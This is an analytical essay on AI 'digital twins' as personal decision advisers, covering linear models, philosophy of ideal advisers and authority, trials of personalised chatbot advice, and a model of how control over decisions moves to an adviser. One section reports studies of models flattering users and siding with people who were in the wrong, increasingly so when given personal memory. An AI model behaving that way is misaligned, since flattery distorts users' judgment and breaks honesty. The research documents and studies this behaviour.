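| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that a formula assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

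Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights beat both every time. This suggests that the judges' contribution was knowing which facts mattered and whether each counted for or against. The models' advantage did not come from capturing a subtle personal way of weighing those facts. In an example from Dawes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the coded features did.

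Ana and her twin could therefore divide the work. She lists what matters to her about a job, such as pay, hours, commute and distance from her sister. The twin then shows her imaginary jobs that vary on these four points, estimates her weights from her answers and applies them to the real offer. Dawes thought that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per cue before they outperform equal ones, so Ana might have to judge 60 to 80 imaginary jobs. If the formula favours the offer and she still wants to refuse, she may just be having a bad evening, or she may have noticed something that is not on her list. The second possibility corresponds to C in the lens equation, and a twin that dismissed it as noise would lose important information that its formula lacks.

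A language-model twin does not get this benefit automatically. Twins repeat their own answers much more reliably than people do. But if a twin consistently applies the priorities of an average person of Ana's age rather than Ana's own, its weights are wrong despite its high Rₛ.

Sometimes just counting can tell you something new about your own life. Dawes describes studies in which people recorded how often they made love and how often they argued with their partners. The first number minus the second predicted how happy they said they were. One participant had been present at every argument but had not added them up until then. When she realised that she and her partner argued more often than they made love, she decided to get a divorce.

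### What should the twin aim at?

The clinicians' formulas could be checked against diagnoses, but Ana's decision has no correct answer to check against, so someone has to decide what standard to judge her twin by.

Ana's twin could try to predict what she would choose. At best, this tells her what she is about to do, which can still be a useful warning. If the twin predicts that she will say yes mainly because she hates disappointing people, she can watch for that. The twin could instead try to recommend what is best for her, but then it needs a standard of what is good for a person. Ana may reasonably reject a standard that comes from the developer or from happiness surveys.

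Ideal-adviser theories are attempts to define a standard that is better than Ana's present wishes but still hers. In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of them would want their actual self to want. His companion paper *Moral Realism* gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

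Michael Smith similarly argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do, in their actual circumstances, if they were fully rational. In a later paper, *Internal Reasons*, he explains why the ideal self has to be an adviser and not an example to copy. He uses the example of a squash player who has just lost badly and feels like hitting his opponent with the racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over, he may lose control, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. In the same way, an Ana who copes well with being alone might happily take the job but still advise the Ana who was lonely for most of a year to turn it down.

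Smith and Railton disagree about how far the answers depend on the individual. Smith thinks that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. Railton thinks a person's good can vary with their own makeup. Railton's view fits a twin better, because on Smith's view an adviser could in principle work out the answer without starting from Ana.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories need. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and some of that knowledge may come only from living them. But an adviser who lives one life after another carries memories into the next, and so cannot experience it as someone who has known nothing else would. The adviser might instead forget each life before starting the next,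 then recover all the memories at once, but Sobel sees no reason to trust the preferences it would then have.

Connie Rosati raises another problem, about authority, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). How a life seems to someone depends on their character, so a shy person and a sociable one would learn different things from the same year in a new city. Someone who could appreciate every possible life would need traits that no single person combines. Ana could ask why the wishes of such a stranger should determine what is good for her.

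A defender can reply by idealising the person less. In a 1996 paper, Rosati herself suggested that the person, when thinking normally and well, must care about what she would want under the improved conditions. Ana could apply this by choosing the corrections herself, for example by asking the twin to predict what she would want after a good night's sleep and a long talk with her sister, with a budget in front of her. She would have reason to care about that answer, but smaller corrections would leave more of her mistakes in place.

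Even a modest version is hard to test. Researchers can measure a twin's fidelity to the actual Ana by asking her, but they can't ask her what she would think after reflection she hasn't yet done. The nearest substitute would be to record the twin's prediction, let Ana gather the information and think, and then compare her conclusion with the prediction. She must not see the prediction before she answers, since it could change her answer.

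### Applying values, inferring them or questioning them

Designers of artificial moral advisers have had to choose among these aims. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed that the user should state the principles and the machine should apply them. For example, Ana might tell it that she won't work for a firm that pollutes, and it would search records she has no time to read. This is close to Engelbart's clerk, and it lets Ana choose her own values.

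Six years later the same two philosophers criticised their own design in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). They object that such an adviser works from a fixed list, while people's values change with experience and often become clear only through their choices. The user can edit the list, but only if she notices it is out of date. The older design does at least let Ana read a list she wrote herself and see exactly which principle led to each piece of advice.

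Their replacement, iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics), would infer the user's values instead. So far it is only a proposal. A language model would learn from material the user selects, such as reflections on ethical questions, social media posts, conversations about dilemmas and perhaps records of behaviour. Giubilini and colleagues argue that people know themselves partly by introspection and partly by drawing conclusions from what they do, as a friend might. A close friend can notice a pattern the person has missed. The researchers describe an environmentalist whose family lives a long flight away. This person has to weigh family against the environment, and also discover which matters more to who they are. A record of past choices is evidence about that.

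Behaviour is poor evidence of values. If Ana turned down every invitation last winter because she was exhausted, iSAGE might wrongly infer that she values solitude. Giubilini and colleagues mention that Amazon and Facebook infer preferences from clicks, but a click may only show what caught someone's attention. Annoni and colleagues include iSAGE among the systems whose "twin" label invites misplaced trust, and a user who trusts the label may accept a false account of herself.

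The best reply is to present each inference as a suggestion the user can check. For example, the system could reasonably ask Ana whether she values solitude, with the invitations she declined listed underneath, rather than tell her so as a finding. Giubilini and colleagues also want the system to help people reflect on who they want to become, which no record can determine. They concede that it is uncertain whether language models can do any of this well.

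Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that asks questions and leaves the conclusions to the user. Their Socratic assistant, which Giubilini and colleagues also discuss, would check whether the user's facts are right, her concepts are clear and her arguments are valid. It might ask Ana what she means by "being there" for her sister, whether two visits a month would count, and how she knows that the firm allows remote work. A good question can help her even if the system models her poorly, so this design depends least on the model's accuracy.

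Giubilini and colleagues object that the assistant relies on introspection, so it cannot reveal a value that Ana doesn't know she has. They also object that its emphasis on logical rigour may favour one view of what morality is and give too little room to emotion. The first objection is a good reason to combine the two designs, so that the assistant's questions draw on the diary. The second seems less serious, because an assistant can ask about a feeling without demanding an argument for it. For example, "What exactly did you dread when you read the offer?" is a good Socratic question.

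### Talking to a future self

Another way to reach a more reflective Ana is to simulate an older one. People tend to overestimate how long an achievement will make them happy or a setback will make them miserable. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier chatbot, Future You, which let people talk to an older version of themselves, reduced their anxiety and strengthened their sense of connection to their future selves. The paper then tests whether simulated future selves change real decisions.

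The participants were 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each undecided between two options, such as accepting a job in New York or staying put. They answered questions about their lives and hopes and supplied a photo and a voice recording. The system aged the face by 30 years, cloned the voice, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write memories of a life after one of the choices. Most participants then talked to one or more of these future selves for about 7 to 10 minutes. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

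- Among people who met only the future self who had chosen their first option, 18.4 per cent switched to that option, compared with 8.1 per cent of the control group. For the second option the figures were 15.4 and 5.3 per cent. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.
- Among people who met both future selves, 34.2 per cent switched one way or the other, compared with 10.8 per cent of the control group. This difference was significant.
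- Some people also met a future self who had chosen a third option, which the system had invented from their goals. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, it might be a professorship in bioengineering. Of this group, 20 per cent chose the new option, while 2.7 per cent of the control group chose something other than their original two. This difference was significant too.

Each group had only about 38 people, so the differences in the one-sided groups come to about four people each. The control group never heard of a tailor-made third option, so it is not surprising that few of them chose something new.

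More importantly, the trial measured whether people changed their minds, which does not show that their judgment improved. The measures closest to better judgment were feelings of conflict, sense of agency and connection to one's future self, and changes in these did not differ significantly between the groups. The control group also came to feel closer to their future selves after simply thinking for a while. Nobody checked what the participants did afterwards.

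The simulated older self has no information about the future. A language model made up its memories from a questionnaire, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed every future self to describe a life that had turned out well. If Ana met an older version of herself, with her own face and voice, who was happy in the new city after 30 years, the meeting would work like an advertisement for the job. The researchers reply that the simulations are meant to prompt reflection, not to predict anything. They recommend telling users this clearly, showing more than one future by default, and letting users correct details that seem wrong. These steps would make the simulations less one-sided, but two cheerful futures would still leave out the regrets that someone in Ana's position most needs to consider.

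The invented third option is less of a problem than the invented memories. If the system suggests that Ana take the job for a six-month trial and keep her flat, she can ask the employer whether that is possible and work out what it would cost. The suggestion may be good even if the twin is wrong about everything else.

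## Does personalised AI advice improve people's decisions?

A twin's suggestion helps Ana only if it leads her to a better decision. The ideal test would give some people an adviser built from their own records, give others the same adviser without the records, and compare the quality of their decisions. Researchers have so far run only parts of this test. They have varied the information a chatbot has about its users, then asked the users what they meant to do, what they did and how they felt. The main trials of personal advice did not measure the quality of the decisions.

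### When the adviser knows something about the user

The most direct trial of personalisation comes from Google DeepMind, whose parent company offers personalised assistants. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One day's topic was how to set boundaries, and another was how to plan a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

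- The control version kept nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory version received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey version received a description of the person, which another model had written from a long questionnaire about their personality, values, work and recent life events.

Participants rated both personalised versions as knowing them better. But most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful, and personalisation did not speed this up.

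After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. On the first day, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the control group and the survey group 0.39 points lower. Dividing these differences by the spread of the answers gives standardised effects (d) of −0.35 and −0.41. Willingness to act then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group, which made up roughly half of its deficit by the fifth day.

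Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may recoil from a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport with it. This cannot explain the memory group's result, because on the first day there were no earlier conversations to remember. The researchers also note that both personalised versions had the same extra instructions for tailoring replies, and that these instructions may have made the advice less welcome. The first-day result may therefore reflect the prompt's wording more than the use of personal data.

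By the end of the trial, participants were also more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking other people fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues think that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a confidant, so people turn to it instead of other people. However, comfort with asking people also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing. Every group talked to a chatbot, so it is also unclear how much of the fall would have happened without one. If the effect is real, it could lead Ana to stop asking her sister, whose opinion is probably more independent of Ana's than her twin's is.

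The study did not measure whether participants acted on the advice or whether their decisions improved. Participants were asked about regret over the information they had shared, not over their choices. In the only task with right answers, they listed uses for a paperclip, believing that they would earn a bonus for each physically possible one. They could look at the AI's suggestions, some of which were impossible. The personalised groups did not accept more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did.

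Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, asked people what they had done after getting advice from AI. In their study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. For half of those who discussed a problem, the model could see their background, questionnaire answers and what they had written about the problem.

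Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. Among those who had discussed a problem, the figure was 77.7 per cent with personalisation and 73.6 per cent without. This is the reverse of the first-day result in the DeepMind trial, but that trial measured intentions straight after a conversation, while the UK study measured reported actions weeks later. The UK model also had details of the problem, which may have made its advice more practical.

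People who talked about their careers were less likely to follow the advice than those who talked about their health (64.8 against 73.0 per cent). But people did not become noticeably more cautious as the stakes rose, and more than 60 per cent followed even the advice with the largest or least reversible consequences. These results are self-reported, and some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had.

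### Following advice and being better off

The same trial found no lasting benefit from the advice for mood or well-being, which Luettgau and colleagues scored by combining ten measures. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, this difference had disappeared. By then, people with a personalised adviser scored slightly higher than people with an unpersonalised one, but no higher than the hobby group.

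People who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. The likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and each person had only one conversation.

A month of conversations did not help either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also randomised whether the AI could draw on earlier chats, and found no effect on people's social or emotional health. Participants who discussed emotional issues ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Some AI products do improve well-being, though that is different from helping people make decisions. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness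 fell faster over a semester among students with access to Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, than among a control group.

Well-being is also a poor measure of a decision's quality, especially after three weeks. If Ana turns down the job because her twin reminded her how lonely she was after her last move, she may have decided well and avoided a bad year, yet feel no different.

Two trials about careers come closer to her situation. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month. One group wrote their goals down without support, another first answered a written questionnaire about their work and priorities, and a third talked to Leon, an AI coach running on Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their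 progress from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.02 for the group without support, 3.34 for the questionnaire group and 3.45 for Leon's group. Leon's group reported significantly more progress than the group without support (d = 0.33), but not significantly more than the questionnaire group (d = 0.08).

Leon's users felt more accountable for their progress and had more specific goals, but they were no more likely than other participants to be pursuing those goals for reasons of their own. Leon may have helped people pursue the goals they had chosen, but there is no sign that it helped them choose better ones.

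The other trial, described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), had the opposite kind of result. Soh and colleagues ran a ten-day programme of career reflection, first with students and then with a national online sample. Some participants did the exercises in conversation with GPT-4o and others in a written journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. Lower commitment could mean that they had come to doubt a poor plan or had lost interest in a sound one, so the result doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

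### Advice that flatters

Some advice seems to make people's judgment worse. The best evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged every one of the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers 51 per cent of the time.

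The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that did one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who received flattering replies felt more in the right than those who were criticised, by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.03 in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been flattered. Even so, people rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to return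 for more advice after receiving them.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval. They did not include a neutral version, and they report that people often took neutral replies as approval. No one independently judged who had behaved badly in the live chats, so we can't tell whether people who came away feeling more in the right were mistaken.

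Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and found less damage to judgment. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, flattery had no measurable effect on intellectual humility, but it left people slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) and more inclined to act on the AI's advice. Flattery clearly leads to different judgments than criticism does, but the evidence that it is worse than neutral advice is weaker.

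Giving a model personal data, as a digital twin would, can make it flatter the user more. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students and compared models' advice with and without this material. Adding a memory profile of the user raised flattering agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1, so personalisation does not have to lead to flattery.

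Making a model blunter does not necessarily improve its advice. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, gave three leading models 1,280 situations from Reddit. An AI judge classified more than 90 per cent of each model's replies as reassuring, compared with 46 per cent of the human replies. The researchers then trained a smaller model to imitate the human replies. It challenged people more often, but many of the challenges were just cynical, and experienced advice-givers thought they would help less in the long run. Ana's twin would have to choose the right moments to disagree with her, as well as the right way to do it.

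### Tasks with a right answer

When a task has a correct answer, researchers can score the person, the AI and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared all three, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

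The result depended largely on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People did much better with the AI's help than without it, but they would have done better still by always accepting its answer. To improve on a more accurate adviser, a person has to recognise when it is wrong, and someone who is bad at spotting fake reviews may also be bad at spotting the AI's mistakes.

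The losses were in tasks where people made decisions. Results were better in tasks where people created something, which seems to include writing advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience of giving advice to rank replies to Reddit users struggling with self-discipline. They ranked replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human ones. In a second study, human replies that an AI had revised ranked first overall, while AI replies that an AI had revised ranked first for expected long-term benefit. The researchers collected opinions about the advice but did not test whether it worked.

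In later medical experiments, access to a language model that performed well alone often did little to improve people's decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians scored 76 per cent on difficult cases, compared with 74 per cent for those using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional-resources group. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people using their usual sources. Some users left out important details, and others missed a correct suggestion.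 A twin that already had the user's background information might help with the first problem, but not with the second.

These were older models, and the best systems are now much further ahead of the people they advise. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a study in *Science* of simulated cases in which the diagnostician had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

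With an adviser this strong, a human veto may cost accuracy. Suppose that the AI is right with probability a. The person overrules it in a share w of the cases where it is right, and replaces its answer with the correct one in a share c of the cases where it is wrong. Their joint accuracy is then

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The veto improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw, where a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, c is the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer, and w is the chance that they reject a right one. When a is 0.83, the person must be more than about 4.9 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one.

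| Right answers rejected (w) | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 83.0% |
| 3% | 30% | 85.6% |
| 10% | 30% | 79.8% |
| 10% | 49% | 83.0% |

These values of w and c are invented. The real ones can't be inferred from the physicians' score of 36 per cent, because a doctor who could not have found the diagnosis might still notice that the AI's answer conflicts with a test result. But the arithmetic shows why a veto that helps when the adviser is weak can do harm when the adviser is strong. If the AI is right only half the time, the person only has to correct wrong answers more often than they reject right ones for the veto to help.

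### Questions of fact and questions of what one wants

Some parts of Ana's decision are like a diagnosis because she can check what her twin tells her about the commute, the rent, or whether the contract lets the firm move her again after a year. She can keep a record of how often she and the twin are each right. If the twin does clearly better, overruling it on a hunch will usually make her less accurate.

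Predictions about Ana's own life are harder to score. If the twin predicts that she will be lonely in the new city and she moves, she will find out whether it was right. But she will not find out how lonely she would have been if she had stayed, and her decision depends on that comparison. A large trial could show whether people who receive such predictions are less lonely on average, but it would not show whether Ana chose correctly.

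The twin cannot score itself the same way on whether living near her sister matters more to her than a better career. Researchers could test whether it predicts her answer, but that would measure fidelity, not whether the advice is good. They could also ask her a year later whether she is content, but people get used to what they have chosen, and a persuasive twin might change what she wants and then get credit for her satisfaction.

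Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want developers to offer a mode trained and tested on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards goals, instead of on what users like at the time. They acknowledge that this is difficult because companies rarely learn what happened after a conversation, and a later outcome is hard to trace back to one piece of advice. Better follow-up would help, but progress towards a goal counts in a twin's favour only if the goal was worth having, and Ana may be asking for advice because she is unsure about her goals.

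The veto formula therefore does not apply to this part of her decision, because it requires knowing how often the adviser is right. Ana can still be wrong about what she wants, for instance when she is exhausted. But the best evidence of such a mistake would be what she thinks once she has rested and reconsidered the offer, so the twin would have to ask her.

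## When does an adviser become the one who decides?

A twin that only makes recommendations could still determine where Ana lives if she always follows them. Philosophers who write about authority have mostly asked who has the right to decide, while economists who study organisations have also asked who controls the decision in practice. The answers can differ, because a twin could gain control of Ana's choice about the job without being given the right to make it.

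### Counsel, command and commission

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes complained that people confuse advice with orders because both use the imperative, as in "Take the job." He distinguished them by the reason behind the words. A commander offers no reason beyond his own will, while a counsellor argues from the good the action will do the listener. A person may have to obey a command, for instance after promising to, but nobody has to follow counsel, because those who ignore it harm only themselves.

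Hobbes makes one exception, for someone who covenants to follow advice and so gives it "the nature of a command". Suppose Ana and her sister cannot agree about the move and promise each other to accept whatever the twin recommends. Its next recommendation will then bind Ana, even though the software has not changed.

Hobbes also thought that an adviser who pushes hard probably has an interest of his own. He compared such an adviser, even one whose advice is good, to a judge who gives a just sentence for a reward. He expected such pressure to work only on crowds, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the reasons. Ana can interrupt her twin whenever she likes, but the twin can also bring up the offer every morning in words chosen to suit her, which no orator could do for each member of a crowd.

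An earlier chapter of the book, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, covers people who act for others. Hobbes takes his terms from the theatre. The "actor" speaks, and the "author" owns what the actor says. An actor who makes an agreement with the author's permission binds the author as if she had made it herself, but only within the limits of that permission. If Ana lets her twin settle a start date and it accepts the job instead, then on Hobbes's account she is not the author of the acceptance, though a court might disagree. Hobbes would hold the actor to the agreement, but that is of little use to an employer when the actor is software.

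Promising and giving permission are both things that Ana does on a particular day. Neither covers an adviser whom she has gradually stopped questioning.

### Does being right more often confer authority?

If the twin usually judges better than Ana, perhaps she should stop questioning it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that legitimate authorities help people do what they already have reason to do. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate to the extent that people are more likely to act as reason requires by following its directives than by following their own judgment.

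Raz also claims that an authority's directive replaces the reasons on which it depends. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz as writing that such a decision "is not just another reason to be added to the others".

Ana's case shows why he thinks so. Suppose the twin weighs her loneliness after the last move against the pay, and recommends refusing. If she treats the recommendation as one reason to refuse and her loneliness as another, she counts the loneliness twice. If she follows the twin only when it agrees with her, she will decide as she would have without it. A better judge can improve her decisions only if she sometimes accepts its verdict over her own. The same logic explains why, in the veto arithmetic, a person who often rejects a strong adviser's correct answers loses accuracy.

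Taken by itself, the thesis seems to give the twin authority over Ana's choice of job if it judges jobs better than she does. A sufficiently observant neighbour would have the same authority. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) says critics commonly object that Raz's account appears to justify too much.

Raz's theory does contain limits. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby finds two conditions in it besides normal justification. The dependence condition requires directives to rest on reasons that already apply to the person. The independence condition excludes matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani examines a further requirement, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. She thinks this requirement causes trouble for the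 theory, but it is sensible for anyone choosing an adviser.

The length of Ana's commute passes all these tests, so she may as well let the twin's estimate replace her guess. The decision about whether to move fails at least two. Many people would rather decide for themselves where to live and whom to live near, even if they might get it wrong, and no track record could show Ana that the twin answers such questions better than she does. A twin that recommends staying because most women her age stay would also fail the dependence condition, since other people's choices are not among Ana's reasons, even if they may be evidence about what would suit her.

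Stephen Darwall rejects the thesis itself. On his "second-personal" account, having authority over someone means having the standing to make demands of them and hold them to account. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) analyses a counterexample Darwall offered and Raz's reply to it. The underlying objection also applies to Ana. Suppose she would do best by treating the twin's word as final, but she ignores it and the job is a disaster. She has been foolish, but she has not wronged the twin, and neither the twin nor its maker is owed an apology. But a manager whose instructions she had agreed to follow could fairly complain if she ignored them, even if the manager's judgment was worse than hers.

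Part of this disagreement is about what "authority" means. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas prefer a minimal definition, on which practical authority is normative authority over action, as opposed to belief. A twin might have authority in a minimal sense like this without Ana owing anyone obedience. But Darwall seems right about the point that matters most to her. The twin's better judgment gives her a reason to listen, and sometimes to defer, but it does not give anyone else the standing to overrule her.

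Deferring may have a downside even when it leads to good decisions. The philosopher Robert Wolff argued that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur (2024) discusses Raz's account of authority as a response to Wolff's position.

### The same argument about whole societies

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether humanity should hand decisions to AI systems much more intelligent than people. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Their case resembles the normal justification thesis. They argue that people should drive much less if driverless cars are demonstrably safer, and that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational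 or even unethical if AI prevents disasters better than any person can. Mills cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said people will want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Critics see a slippery slope towards forfeiting free will. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

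Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026).

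The two sides disagree less than it seems. Amodei also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse, which is nearly Raz's independence condition. Keeping human drivers would be hard to defend if it led to avoidable road deaths. But the critics are right that a series of sensible handovers could add up to a larger one that nobody chose. Dean Ball of OpenAI said in a lecture that people in the industry expect machines to take over because it seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it would be good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

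Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task helps Ana less, because accepting a job by email is a task that software can complete from start to finish, but it also determines where she will live.

### How control can move while the right stays put

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most political philosophers distinguish authority as a right from de facto authority, a purely descriptive notion. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes a similar distinction within firms between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but will accept it if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. The subordinate then has real authority.

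Their model can be applied to Ana, who has several possible replies to the employer, such as accepting, refusing, asking for a later start or proposing a six-month trial. The best reply for her has a value of 1, and doing nothing has a value of 0. Some replies would be so bad that she would rather do nothing than choose blindly.

- E is the probability that Ana finds out for herself which reply is best. If she does, she chooses it.
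- e is the probability that the twin finds the reply that ranks highest by its own criteria.
- a is how much the twin's favourite is worth to her on average, so it measures how far the twin's aims agree with hers.

If the twin finds its favourite and Ana has found nothing, she accepts its proposal, because a is better than 0. The twin's real authority is the probability of this happening, (1 − E)e. Finding out takes effort, which costs her E²/2 in this example. Her expected payoff is

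E + (1 − E)ea − E²/2

A little more effort makes it more likely that she gets 1 from her own choice instead of an average of ea from relying on the twin. The gain per unit of E is therefore 1 − ea, and the extra cost per unit is E. She does best where the two are equal:

E = 1 − ae

Putting this back into the formulas gives a payoff of (1 + a²e²)/2 and real authority of ae². The values of a and e below are invented.

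| | e | a | E | Ana's payoff | Twin's real authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No twin | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Moderately informed twin | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Well-informed twin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Aims drift apart, Ana doesn't notice | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Aims drift apart, Ana notices | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

When the twin becomes better informed, Ana's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.83, and the twin's real authority more than triples. Ana makes fewer enquiries of her own because that is now her best choice, though she keeps the right to overrule the twin throughout.

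Now suppose that a falls from 0.9 to 0.5 without Ana noticing. This can happen without anyone tampering with the twin, for example, if she has changed over the past year but the twin still bases its advice on an old diary. She keeps checking as little as before, and her payoff falls to 0.54, only slightly more than she would get with no twin. If she noticed the drop, she would check more and get 0.60.

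If she assumes that the agreement is a when it is really a′, the difference the twin makes to her payoff, compared with having no twin, is

ae²(a′ − a/2)

The first part, ae², is the twin's real authority, so giving it more control increases both her gain when it serves her well and her loss when it doesn't. With this cost of effort, she is worse off than with no twin if the actual agreement is less than half of what she assumes. Making the twin better informed doesn't change that threshold, and below it, a better-informed twin harms her more.

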